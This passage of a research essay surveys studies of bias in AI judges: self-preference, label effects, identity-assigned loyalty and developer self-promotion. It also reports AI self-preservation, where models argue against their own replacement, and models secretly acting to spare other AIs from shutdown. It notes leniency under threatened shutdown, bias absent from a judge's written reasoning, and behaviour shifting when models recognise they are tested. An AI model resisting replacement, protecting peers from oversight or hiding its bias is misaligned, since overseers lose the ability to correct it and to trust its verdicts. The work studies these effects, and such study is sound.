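An early explanation was that models recognize their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models summarize news articles, then asked each model to pick out its own summaries and, separately, to say which summaries were better. Models that recognized their own summaries more reliably also favored them more strongly. Extra training that changed how well models recognized their own summaries also changed how strongly they favored them.

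Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation based on familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. If a model reading a text gives its successive words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 4, the text has a perplexity of 4, and if every probability was 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges gave low-perplexity text higher marks than people did, regardless of its source.

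A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity, meaning that the text is predictable to that model. A judge that rewards predictable text will favor its own output without recognizing it as its own, and will also favor the output of other models that learned to write in a similar way. Familiarity could therefore explain the preference that models shared in Laurito's experiments, although neither Laurito nor Żatuchin measured perplexity.

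Other evidence points to style. According to Żatuchin, the 2025 study *Beyond the Surface* found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The rest must come from something rewriting doesn't change, such as the answers' content.

### Preferences that models have earned

A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, programming and factual questions with checkable answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers, and those answers were usually correct. The preference was unjustified only when a model chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one.

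Even then, self-preference may not be the cause. A model that got a question wrong is badly placed to judge answers to it, and it might have picked any wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and measured how often it chose its own wrong answer over a right one. Then they replaced its answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference between the two rates can be self-preference:

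excess = rate of choosing its own wrong answer − rate of choosing another model's wrong answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. The 19-point difference is less than a third of what would have been measured without the comparison to other models' answers.

Roytburg and colleagues ran this check with 16 models on nine sets of tasks. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4% unexplained. In 44% of the experiments, the unexplained part was zero or negative. The researchers also repeated the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose another model's weaker summary more often than their own, by 18 to 23 points. Some of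 those comparisons used only 59 to 173 summaries, but they cast doubt on the result that first made self-recognition look important.

The remainder averaged 10.4% but varied widely between models. Most of the smallest models showed no excess, but several of the larger ones did, and on MMLU the excess reached 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Since organizations are likely to choose a capable model as a judge, the low average may lead them to underestimate the excess.

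### Judges that favor themselves and judges that do the opposite

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer their own answers to others of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers took the rate at which each judge chose its own answer and, to remove the effect of general tastes, subtracted the rate at which the same judge chose a given answer when both answers came from other models.

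Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%.

This method's weak point is that two AI judges decide which answers are equal in quality. If they share biases with some of the 20 models, answers they mark as equal may not be. Three human experts sorted some of the hardest cases by quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Errors of that size could change the result for a judge whose score is near zero, but they are unlikely to explain differences of more than 20 points in both directions.

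One might expect more precise instructions to reduce the bias by leaving less room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges that answer yes or no to specific criteria that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether a program passes a certain test. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output on criteria it had failed, and divided the judge's rate for its own output by its rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

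On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so even its high ratio reflects relatively few mistakes. A strong model's errors may also be harder for any judge to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models on tests that both GPT-5's program and the other model's had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to excuse its own failures as the other model's. Not every judge favored itself, and the ratio for Qwen 3 235B was slightly below 1.

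They also tested both early explanations on the nine judges with open weights. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference should vanish when a judge's own text is compared with equally predictable text from elsewhere. The ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable programs, although it was only 1.03 among medical answers. Recognition made a bigger difference. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a model's most typical outputs may be both the easiest for it to recognize and the ones it is most likely to favor.

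Another test with exact checking found no evidence that models favor their own work. Guey and Bougault (2026), cited by Żatuchin, had models write drafts that broke an instruction, then offered a correction that a program had confirmed to be right. A model that favored its own work should have rejected more of these corrections than a model that had not written the draft. The rejection rate was instead about 5 points lower for models that had written the draft, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to exclude an effect of less than about 13 points. It also asked the models to accept a repair, which may be easier than preferring a competitor's answer.

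### Eight recent models on medical questions

Ansari and colleagues tested eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing doctors in the United States had submitted to a medical information service. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, seeing them in random order and without the models' names. The researchers measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. If the others ranked it fourth on average and its own model ranked it second, the bias was +2.

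All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and showing the judges the authors' names changed it little. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97, but the other judges already placed its answers about second on average, so there was almost no room for a larger bias.

Researchers cannot measure a judge's self-preference just by counting how often it ranks its own answers first. The two Qwen models gave the weakest answers and ranked them above a competitor's in only 30% and 19% of comparisons, but both still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

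Comparing how different models rank the same answer removes differences in quality, but not differences of opinion. A model that recommends a certain drug as the best treatment will probably also rank that recommendation highly when it acts as a judge. If the other seven models rank it lower, the result looks like self-preference even if the first model is right. Doctors could settle such cases, but they had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

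The preference extends to related models. Judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although this figure includes the judges' own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' preferences with those of people, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Judges favored their own family in nine of the 12 cases where they assessed answers from a related model. The preference was clearest when they judged overall quality and how natural the writing sounded, where taste has the most influence.

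These findings may be compatible with Żatuchin's. In Laurito's experiments, every choice was between machine-written and human-written text, so a strong preference for machine prose could decide most choices regardless of which model wrote it. The texts were also short descriptions of the same item, so they contained few opinions for the judge to agree with. In the medical study, models wrote all the answers, so a general preference for machine prose could not distinguish between them. Its judges were also about two years newer. Any of these differences might explain why an own-model bias appeared in only one study, but neither study varied them separately.

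For the foundation, the size of each effect depends on who is competing. An applicant who writes without AI is most at risk from the models' shared preference for machine-written text, which she would also face at a foundation that used a different company's model. If two applicants both used chatbots, any advantage would come mainly from self-preference, and it could shift to the other applicant if the foundation switched to a different model as its judge.

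### What each cause implies about a stake

If an AI judge prefers its own answer because the answer is right, that is not favoritism. The developer may still profit from the verdict, but it does so fairly. Such a preference is not evidence either way about whether the model has a stake.

Familiarity produces the same sort of favoritism as the examiner's liking for short, plain sentences. In the equation used earlier, score = merit + *b* + *k* × *g*, it adds to the fixed bonus *b*. This bonus should go to anyone whose writing the judge finds predictable, including a person who happens to write like a chatbot. The judge need not gain from the result, or even detect that a machine wrote the text.

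Agreement is harder to classify. A human reviewer often gives high marks to work that shares her opinions, and she may sincerely think it is better. If she has built her career on those opinions, she also has a stake in them. A language model that agrees with its own earlier answer shares that answer's opinion, but these experiments show no sign that the opinion serves a lasting project of the model's.

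Self-recognition would matter more, because a judge that wanted to help its own model would need to identify that model's work. But recognition only makes such favoritism possible. The father judging the drawing contest is partial because he cares who wins. If he didn't care, knowing which drawing was his daughter's wouldn't affect his decision.

Yang and colleagues call a judge "Machiavellian" if it can tell good answers from bad ones and still favors its own. The name implies a strategy, but their experiment measured only choices. Nine judges also leaned against their own answers, and so many exceptions would be surprising if models generally had an interest in their own success and acted on it. A judge with a stake may overcompensate to seem independent, but a more ordinary possibility for models is that some developers train them to be modest about their own work.

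None of these experiments changed what a model stood to gain from its verdict, so they can't distinguish a fixed taste for machine-written text from a preference that depends on what the model could gain. Żatuchin's *γ* has the same limitation. A premium of zero makes it unlikely that a judge was helping its own model in particular, but a premium of 10 points could come from familiarity alone.

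## Whether AI favoritism follows identity and consequences

In the blind comparisons, the judges did not know who had written each text, and their verdicts had no consequences for any AI system, so they had little basis for acting out of self-interest. A self-interested judge should favor its own side more when it knows which side that is, and more still when more depends on the result. Researchers have tested both predictions by changing the label on a text, the identity they give the judge, and the announced consequences of a low score.

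### What an "AI" label does to a verdict

Attribution bias is a change in judgment caused only by what the judge is told about who made the work. If the foundation's judge had an interest in the success of AI, telling it that a chatbot wrote the river application should help the application.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tests this using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage matched the style better. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's.

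| Who was choosing | Chose GPT-4's passage, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Models chose GPT-4's passage 34.3 points more often when it carried the human label than when Queneau's did, while people chose it only 13.7 points more often. All 13 models favored the human label, each more strongly than people did on average.

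The original labels named a celebrated author for one text and called the other "AI-generated," so prestige could have explained the result. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored," and again with "an award-winning AI" and "a human." The bias was about as large as before in both tests. They also had 14 models write passages and judge one another's against Queneau's. The models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, so the penalty was not limited to GPT-4's writing.

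Each model also gave a short reason for its choice, and the reasons often changed with the labels. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt at it used the letter nine times. Models chose GPT-4's passage in 28.9% of runs when it was labeled correctly and in 63.9% when it was labeled as human-written, and one explanation included praise for successfully avoiding the letter. People were less likely to choose the passage under the human label, although only about 30 people saw each version.

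Class interest predicts the opposite. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passages less often than people did. This counts against the objection that the models were overcompensating, like Thompson's professor with industry ties, because a judge hiding a loyalty to AI should favor it when nobody can tell. Subtracting people's rate from the models' rate, as Laurito and colleagues did for product descriptions, gives an AI-AI bias of about minus 6 points on these passages.

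Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed a prejudice against machine-made art from human writing that criticizes it, and that post-training taught them to defer to human judgment. They also cite research showing that people trust algorithms for forecasts but distrust them on taste. Models may be repeating these views of what machines are good at, which could explain why Soffer's models gave extra weight to AI assistants on school science questions while Haverals and Martin's models marked AI down for literary style.

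The effect looks weaker in more recent models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon give 90 model-written texts marks out of 10. The file name attributed each text to a chatbot, to a person called Sergey, Chen or Catherine, or to no one. All three models gave higher marks under the human names than under the chatbot names, but only by 0.11 to 0.13 points. On four documents Popov wrote himself, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly higher marks under the chatbot names, while the other two gave lower ones. The method probably explains part of the difference in size, since small preferences show up more clearly in pairwise choices than in scores.

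The same judge can prefer machine-written prose and penalize work labeled "AI". In the river case, the judge might give the chatbot-written plan two extra points for its style, then take them away if the applicant disclosed how he wrote it. The applicant would then do best by using a chatbot and not disclosing it.

### When a model knows its own name

A model might be indifferent to AI as a class and still favor itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested this with a word-association task. The model receives a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and writes one of two names after each. If it attaches "GPT" to words like "love" and "Gemini" to words like "war," it favors GPT. A score of 50% means no preference.

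On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favored their own names, with scores between 87% and 98%. When the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface (API) instead, its preference disappeared. They suspected that the model could no longer identify itself. A chatbot's website normally adds a system prompt, hidden instructions placed before the user's text, which typically begins by stating which chatbot the model is. Without that line, GPT-4o claimed to be Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was.

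Lehr and colleagues then added the missing line, giving either the model's real name or its rival's. The table shows how strongly each model favored its real name.

| Model and comparison | No identity given | True name given | Rival's name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 52.7% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | – | 98.9% | 55.6% |
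| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | – | 89.5% | 11.8% |

When one false sentence assigned GPT-4o a competitor's name, it attached nearly every pleasant word to that competitor. The effect also appeared with "Kingo," a model the researchers invented, so it did not require a prior opinion of the name. The preference extended to the company behind the assigned name, even when that company was also invented.

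Word associations don't necessarily affect decisions, so Lehr and colleagues posed as managers asking for advice and had the models rate their options on a seven-point scale. One test concerned a job candidate who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another, and the others concerned a security product and a medical chatbot, each built on one of the models. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The widest gap was in the medical test, where GPT-4o identified as Gemini rated the safety of a Gemini-powered chatbot at 5.12 and a GPT-powered one at 4.57.

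In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched its assigned identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for all four exceptions, including one in which it favored the other option. Most gaps were smaller than a quarter of a point, but they could still decide a close contest because models use only a narrow part of a rating scale.

Lehr and colleagues doubt that the models were only acting a part, because an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference, and a model that was following instructions to play a role should have switched to playing an unbiased one. But an instruction to be neutral may fail to remove a learned association, wherever the association came from. Another control is more convincing. The statement "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so the mere presence of the name was not the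 cause.

The researchers also replaced the names with pronouns. With no identity assigned, both models attached pleasant words to "me" and unpleasant ones to "them." Lehr and colleagues conclude that models already associate the self with what is good, and that a name gives this association a target. People make the same association and wrote most of the training text, so a model could have copied self-love from them, just as it may have copied their favoritism toward groups.

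### Names, reputations and the words "your own"

A model's name also carries a reputation, which can outweigh any favoritism toward that name. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's work. Gemini chose its own output 45.3% of the time without labels and 11.3% of the time with correct labels. Either the model associated the name "Gemini" with worse work, or it did not recognize the name as its own.

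Popov's results also give little support to the idea that chatbots are loyal to their own name. On his own four documents, when the text was labeled as the work of the judge's own model family instead of a rival's, Gemini 4 Argon's marks were 0.05 points higher on average, GPT-6.1 Sol's were 0.04 lower and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 0.10 lower. The effect on Claude's marks varied widely between documents. Its own label added 0.75 points to the mark for a sample exam answer and took 0.56 off the mark for an extract from a popular book. A stable loyalty should not depend so heavily on the document.

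For the 90 model-written texts, Popov could separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the name, and most of the self-preference came from something in the text. When the file name gave no author, Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than judges' general tastes and the texts' general appeal would predict. GPT scored its family's texts 0.34 points higher, and Claude scored its family's 0.28 points lower. Labeling those texts with the correct family name instead of a rival's added 0.16 points for Gemini and 0.02 for GPT, and had no clear effect for Claude.

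In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models had recognizably different tastes, but none had written the sentences, so the judges could not respond to a model's writing style. Without labels identifying who had made each selection, the judges showed no general self-preference after the researchers accounted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

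They then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed the judge each selection with the label "your own selection" and, separately, with the label "another language model." Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, regardless of who had made them. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

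The same labels also affected marks for research proposals, which resemble grant applications more closely. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall mark by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale. Marks for novelty and excitement also rose, but those for feasibility fell by 0.12. A judge trying to promote its own side would have had no reason to lower the feasibility marks.

Only the rival's label mentioned a language model, so a general penalty for AI work could explain part of the gap. That penalty can't explain why eight of the ten judges gave higher scores when the selection was labeled as their own than when it had no label. Consistency might explain this, because "your own selection" implies that the judge has already picked these elements as the most useful ones, and a low mark would contradict that choice. Chae and colleagues could test this with a label such as "a selection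 you approved earlier," which implies the same commitment without authorship.

### Which self a model could favor

These results allow two readings. One is that there is no lasting self for the favoritism to benefit. A model protecting its own interests should side with the real GPT-4o even if someone calls it Gemini. Instead, one sentence changed which model it favored, and its preference would change back in the next conversation. On Feinberg's account, a preference that an operator can reverse by editing a line is not stable enough to create an interest.

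On the other reading, the model favors whatever identity it is given. A model that acts on a false name could still be self-interested, because people also act on mistaken beliefs about their interests. A judge who wrongly thought she owned shares in a company might favor it in the hope of profit, and her motive would be self-interested even though she stood to gain nothing. An assigned identity can also become a real one, as it did for the Janissaries.

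The Janissaries kept their new identity for life, which gave them time to develop interests tied to it. A language model loses its assigned identity when the conversation ends, but an operator can put the same line assigning it at the top of every conversation. The model would then show the same loyalty in millions of separate conversations. That loyalty would be stable for anyone seeking a fair verdict, although the operator could still remove it.

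Several things could count as the "self" in question:

- The model's parameters. The false-name experiments count against loyalty to these, because the parameters stayed the same while the preference reversed.
- The named character in the conversation. The word-association results fit this best, although labels bearing chatbots' names had weak and inconsistent effects on recent models.
- The model family, including later versions. The unlabeled preferences in Popov's study could point this way, but familiarity with the family's style would produce them too.
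- AI systems as a class. The penalty for AI labels counts against any general loyalty of this kind.

Assigned loyalty fits the experiments with "me" and "your own" better than the view that models have no side, but it is still only partiality. Neither Lehr nor Chae gave the judge anything to gain, so their results cannot show that it was pursuing a benefit for the identity it had been assigned.

### When the judge's own place is at stake

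*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) did give the judge something to lose. A model had to advise whether an organization should replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. It considered each case twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. A consistent adviser might recommend switching or not, but should give the same advice in both roles.

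The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but switching to the new one when it played the new one. Across 1,000 cases, 13 of 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Models playing the old system often raised switching costs and operational risks that the case had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same concerns when playing the new one.

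The reversals were most common when the new system was less than two percentage points better, a gap small enough that either choice could be defended. As outside arbiters, the same models also tended to keep the old system when the improvement was small, but they accepted the new one as the gap grew. The most biased models required a larger improvement when they played the old system themselves, so ordinary caution about change does not fully explain their answers.

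The relationship between the current system and its replacement also mattered. One version of Qwen3 30B reversed itself in 76.6% of cases. The rate fell to 67.9% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, and rose to 81.4% when the prompt mentioned a competitor. In a separate test with real models' names and results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. The current model is replaced in either case, so if these models were protecting a self, that self included related successors.

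This is the best evidence so far that a model's verdict can respond to its own functional stake, but the experiment changed the model's role and its potential loss at the same time. The role alone could explain the result, just as a lawyer argues for whichever client hires her. A model cast as the threatened system might also imitate the many fictional machines that resist being switched off. To separate role from loss, researchers could tell the current system that it will stay in service elsewhere whatever it recommends. If it still defended its place just as strongly, the role would be the likelier cause.

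Low bias rates are also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger in the test with real names, including some with weaker results, so it may have been deferring rather than judging fairly. Reasoning reduced the bias in the models whose reasoning the researchers could vary. Qwen3 8B, for example, reversed itself in 85.6% of cases without reasoning and 41.6% with it. But some models recognized that they were being tested, so a lower rate could reflect either better judgment or better behavior under observation.

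### Telling judges what a low score will do

An AI judge in a grant program seldom decides its own future, but its verdicts may affect other AI systems. Stakes framing means telling a judge the consequences of its verdict while keeping the judged work the same. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether judges grade a model more leniently when more depends on the score.

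The researchers collected 1,520 responses to questions, including requests for dangerous information, and had three open-weight models label every response safe or unsafe. Each model judged each response under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a paragraph marked "IMPORTANT CONTEXT." One said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with consistently high scores would be used by millions of people.

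The announcements had their clearest effect on borderline responses, such as one that explained which household chemicals react together but left out the safety warnings. The table gives the percentage of borderline responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | No announcement | Low scores mean retraining | Low scores mean shutdown | High scores mean deployment |
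|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every announcement made every judge more lenient here. DeepSeek-R1 changed most, calling 33.1% of the responses unsafe with no announcement and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. On borderline responses from WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, the same announcement raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of unsafe verdicts from 34.9% to 37.2%. Across all the kinds of response on both benchmarks, unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10.

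Gupta and colleagues report an average drop of about 3 percentage points for each announcement. Averaging the detailed results for the two benchmarks gives smaller drops, about 2 points for retraining and just over 1 each for shutdown and deployment.

An interest in the success of AI could produce this leniency. Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the result a "deployment paradox." It is a paradox only if we assume the judge is acting for the public. A judge that favored AI systems would try to save them from shutdown and help them reach more users, so it would be lenient in all three cases. Such a judge should be most lenient when the model faces permanent shutdown, but the threat of retraining had at least as large an effect.

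The AI judge may also be reluctant to cause harm, as a human examiner might hesitate to fail a student who would lose a scholarship, without feeling loyalty to students as a class. That would explain leniency before a shutdown, but it does not fit the deployment case well, because passing a harmful model could expose millions of people to it. Nor does it explain why some verdicts became harsher. On a set of ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 rated 55.0% of refusals as unsafe when no consequences were announced, and 66.3% when low scores would lead to shutdown.

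The leniency may also have little to do with consequences. All three announcements sounded emphatic and official, and they mentioned monitoring, audits or scores, so a judge might have assumed that the responses came from established systems that had already passed other checks. Any long paragraph in the same tone might have shifted the verdicts by a few points.

Gupta's baseline cannot rule this out, because it has no added paragraph. The study needs a control with an equally emphatic announcement but nothing at stake, such as a statement that the evaluation is part of an annual program and staff will archive the results. Two further versions would help separate self-interest from mercy. In one, high scores would lead to the model's retirement, so a judge siding with the model would have to give it low scores. In the other, the responses would come from a person who would lose their job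 if the scores were low. If the judge were as lenient toward the person, loyalty to AI would not explain the leniency.

Even with those controls, the experiment would be about a judge's attitude to other systems. The announcements described what would happen to the models under evaluation, not to the judge, so the judge had at most an indirect stake, like that of Feinberg's parent in a child's welfare.

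Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the announcements in its written reasoning across 4,560 judgments, and they conclude that people who read a judge's reasoning would not discover this bias. Their evidence is a keyword search that found no matches, although the list included common words such as "consequence," "permanently" and "production." It would be surprising if none of these appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have failed. People need to check the claim by reading a sample of the reasoning.

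### Protecting AI and human colleagues

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models sometimes act to spare another AI from shutdown without being asked, and that this tendency was stronger when the other AI had been cooperative in the past. This behavior looks more like solidarity than anything in the experiments with labels.

Prompt wording could again be part of the cause. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings about models protecting themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of completing a goal. But Dawn Song, who led the research on peers, told Fortune that the prompts in her team's experiments did not mention protecting the other model. The models learned about their relationship with it from documents they found during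 the task.

If the behavior came from a shared interest among AI systems, it should be weaker when the colleague is a person. A 2026 replication tested this on four models by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, while keeping the history of the working relationship the same. The rates at which the models protected the AI and the human did not differ significantly.

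The comparison counts against class interest, which requires members to treat their own kind better than outsiders, although a test of this size could have missed a modest difference. A judge that protects everyone it has worked with is still unreliable. Human officials also find it hard to condemn a colleague who has treated them well. The same weakness could affect a grant program if the judge had spent months working with one of the applicants, whether a person or an AI agent.

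## How a bias can serve an interest the judge does not have

The experiments so far give little sign that AI judges act on behalf of AI systems as a class. Critics of the "no stake" argument can accept this and still be concerned. The judge may serve a developer that does have a stake. Its preferences may spread unintentionally into later models. Small losses may add up until the people it disfavors are effectively shut out. The judge could also acquire a stake of its own in office.

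### The developer's stake

The companies that train language models also sell them, so they gain when a model recommends its maker's products. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) audited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the models to rank the competing companies' products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks, then compared the rankings with the products' results on standard tests. Models from all three companies ranked their own company's products higher than those results justified, by 0.2 positions on average. The bias was strongest in OpenAI's models.

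A model that ranked fairly four times out of five, and moved its maker's product up one place the fifth time, would raise that product by an average of 0.2 places. That shift is small, but at the top of a list it would decide some purchases. Comparing rankings with benchmarks cannot show what causes the shift. A model might depart from the test results for a good reason, such as price or reliability, or it might be relying on old results. A famous company might also rank too high with every model, including those made by its rivals.

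*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) controls for how famous a company's services are. The researchers gave 13 models 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or translating text, which a program could do with services from several companies. Ten of the models each had ties to one of those companies, and three had none. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose its own company's services than the three unaffiliated models did on the same task, so a service that all the models choose equally often doesn't raise the score.

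Six of the ten models showed a clear bias, the largest being 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents and wrote programs of ten files each, that figure rose to 39.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tended to avoid Google's services in the simpler test, but as an agent it favored them by 16.3 points. If Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a Google service in the first file, Google also accounted for about 90% of its choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. Catal and colleagues warn against reading any of this as evidence of intent, since a model from Google may just have seen more of Google's documentation.

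Developers can also introduce their own interests through instructions. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic's coding product and through the plain programming interface. In one test, the model had to write code that called some company's AI, and the prompt described OpenAI's tools as faster and better documented. It chose Anthropic's tools in 88% of runs inside the product and 16% outside it. In another test, it had to appoint an AI judge for jobs such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract. Even when the prompt recommended a competitor, it appointed Claude in 92% of runs inside the product and 7% outside it.

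The product's instructions described a tool for working with Anthropic's software. Nothing in the product explicitly told the model to prefer Anthropic, but in the coding test the model cited that description in its written reasoning as a reason to stay with Anthropic. When it graded code, it scored work labeled as Claude's and work labeled as a rival's about equally. A foundation that tested only the model's grading would have missed both habits.

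The lean toward the developer varies across models and tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated the chance that an AI bubble would burst within five years, for a user thinking of investing in a named company. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned slightly in Anthropic's favor, GPT-5.5 showed no lean toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher chance of a crash when the company was Google. OpenAI's models promoted their maker most in Dubash and Friedler's audit, but GPT-5.5 did not favor it here, so the tendency seems to depend on the question and perhaps on the version of the model. As with models' liking for their own company's name, results on one task poorly predict results on another.

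A judge's honesty does not protect against its developer's stake. A customs officer who applies a tariff that sugar growers wrote may own no sugar, take no bribes and charge every importer exactly what the tariff requires, but importers still pay for the growers' greed. His good reputation may even help the growers, since importers who trust him have less reason to ask who drafted the tariff. Replacing him with another honest officer would change nothing. Bentham's conscientious judges were in a similar position when they took special care to apply rules that earlier lawyers had written for profit.

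Defenders of AI judges can reply that this is an ordinary commercial conflict of interest, which is easier to deal with than a hidden motive. The foundation knows which company made its judge, so it can ask what the company sells and avoid using its model in decisions where those products compete. Some of these biases are also easy to counteract. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a hint of sponsorship in the operator's instructions led most models to recommend a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) from the user was enough to counteract the effect in twelve models. However, the woman with the river project cannot make such a request, because she cannot add to the foundation's instructions.

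A single developer's stake would not explain the preference for rivals' text that Żatuchin found, but that preference could still serve the industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI options first when giving advice on subjects such as investment, education and careers. Every developer benefits a little from that, but the benefit goes to the companies rather than the models. The models would also show the same bias if their common training text had simply been enthusiastic about AI.

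### How a preference could spread through training

Some verdicts by AI judges decide what later models will be like. Post-training requires a great many comparisons between answers, and human raters are expensive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this cost led researchers to have language models make the comparisons. A judge's taste can then spread in four steps:

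1. A model writes two answers to each request, and some of them happen to be in a style that the judge likes.
2. The judge picks a winner. Where the answers are equally good, its taste tips some of the choices.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write as the winners did.
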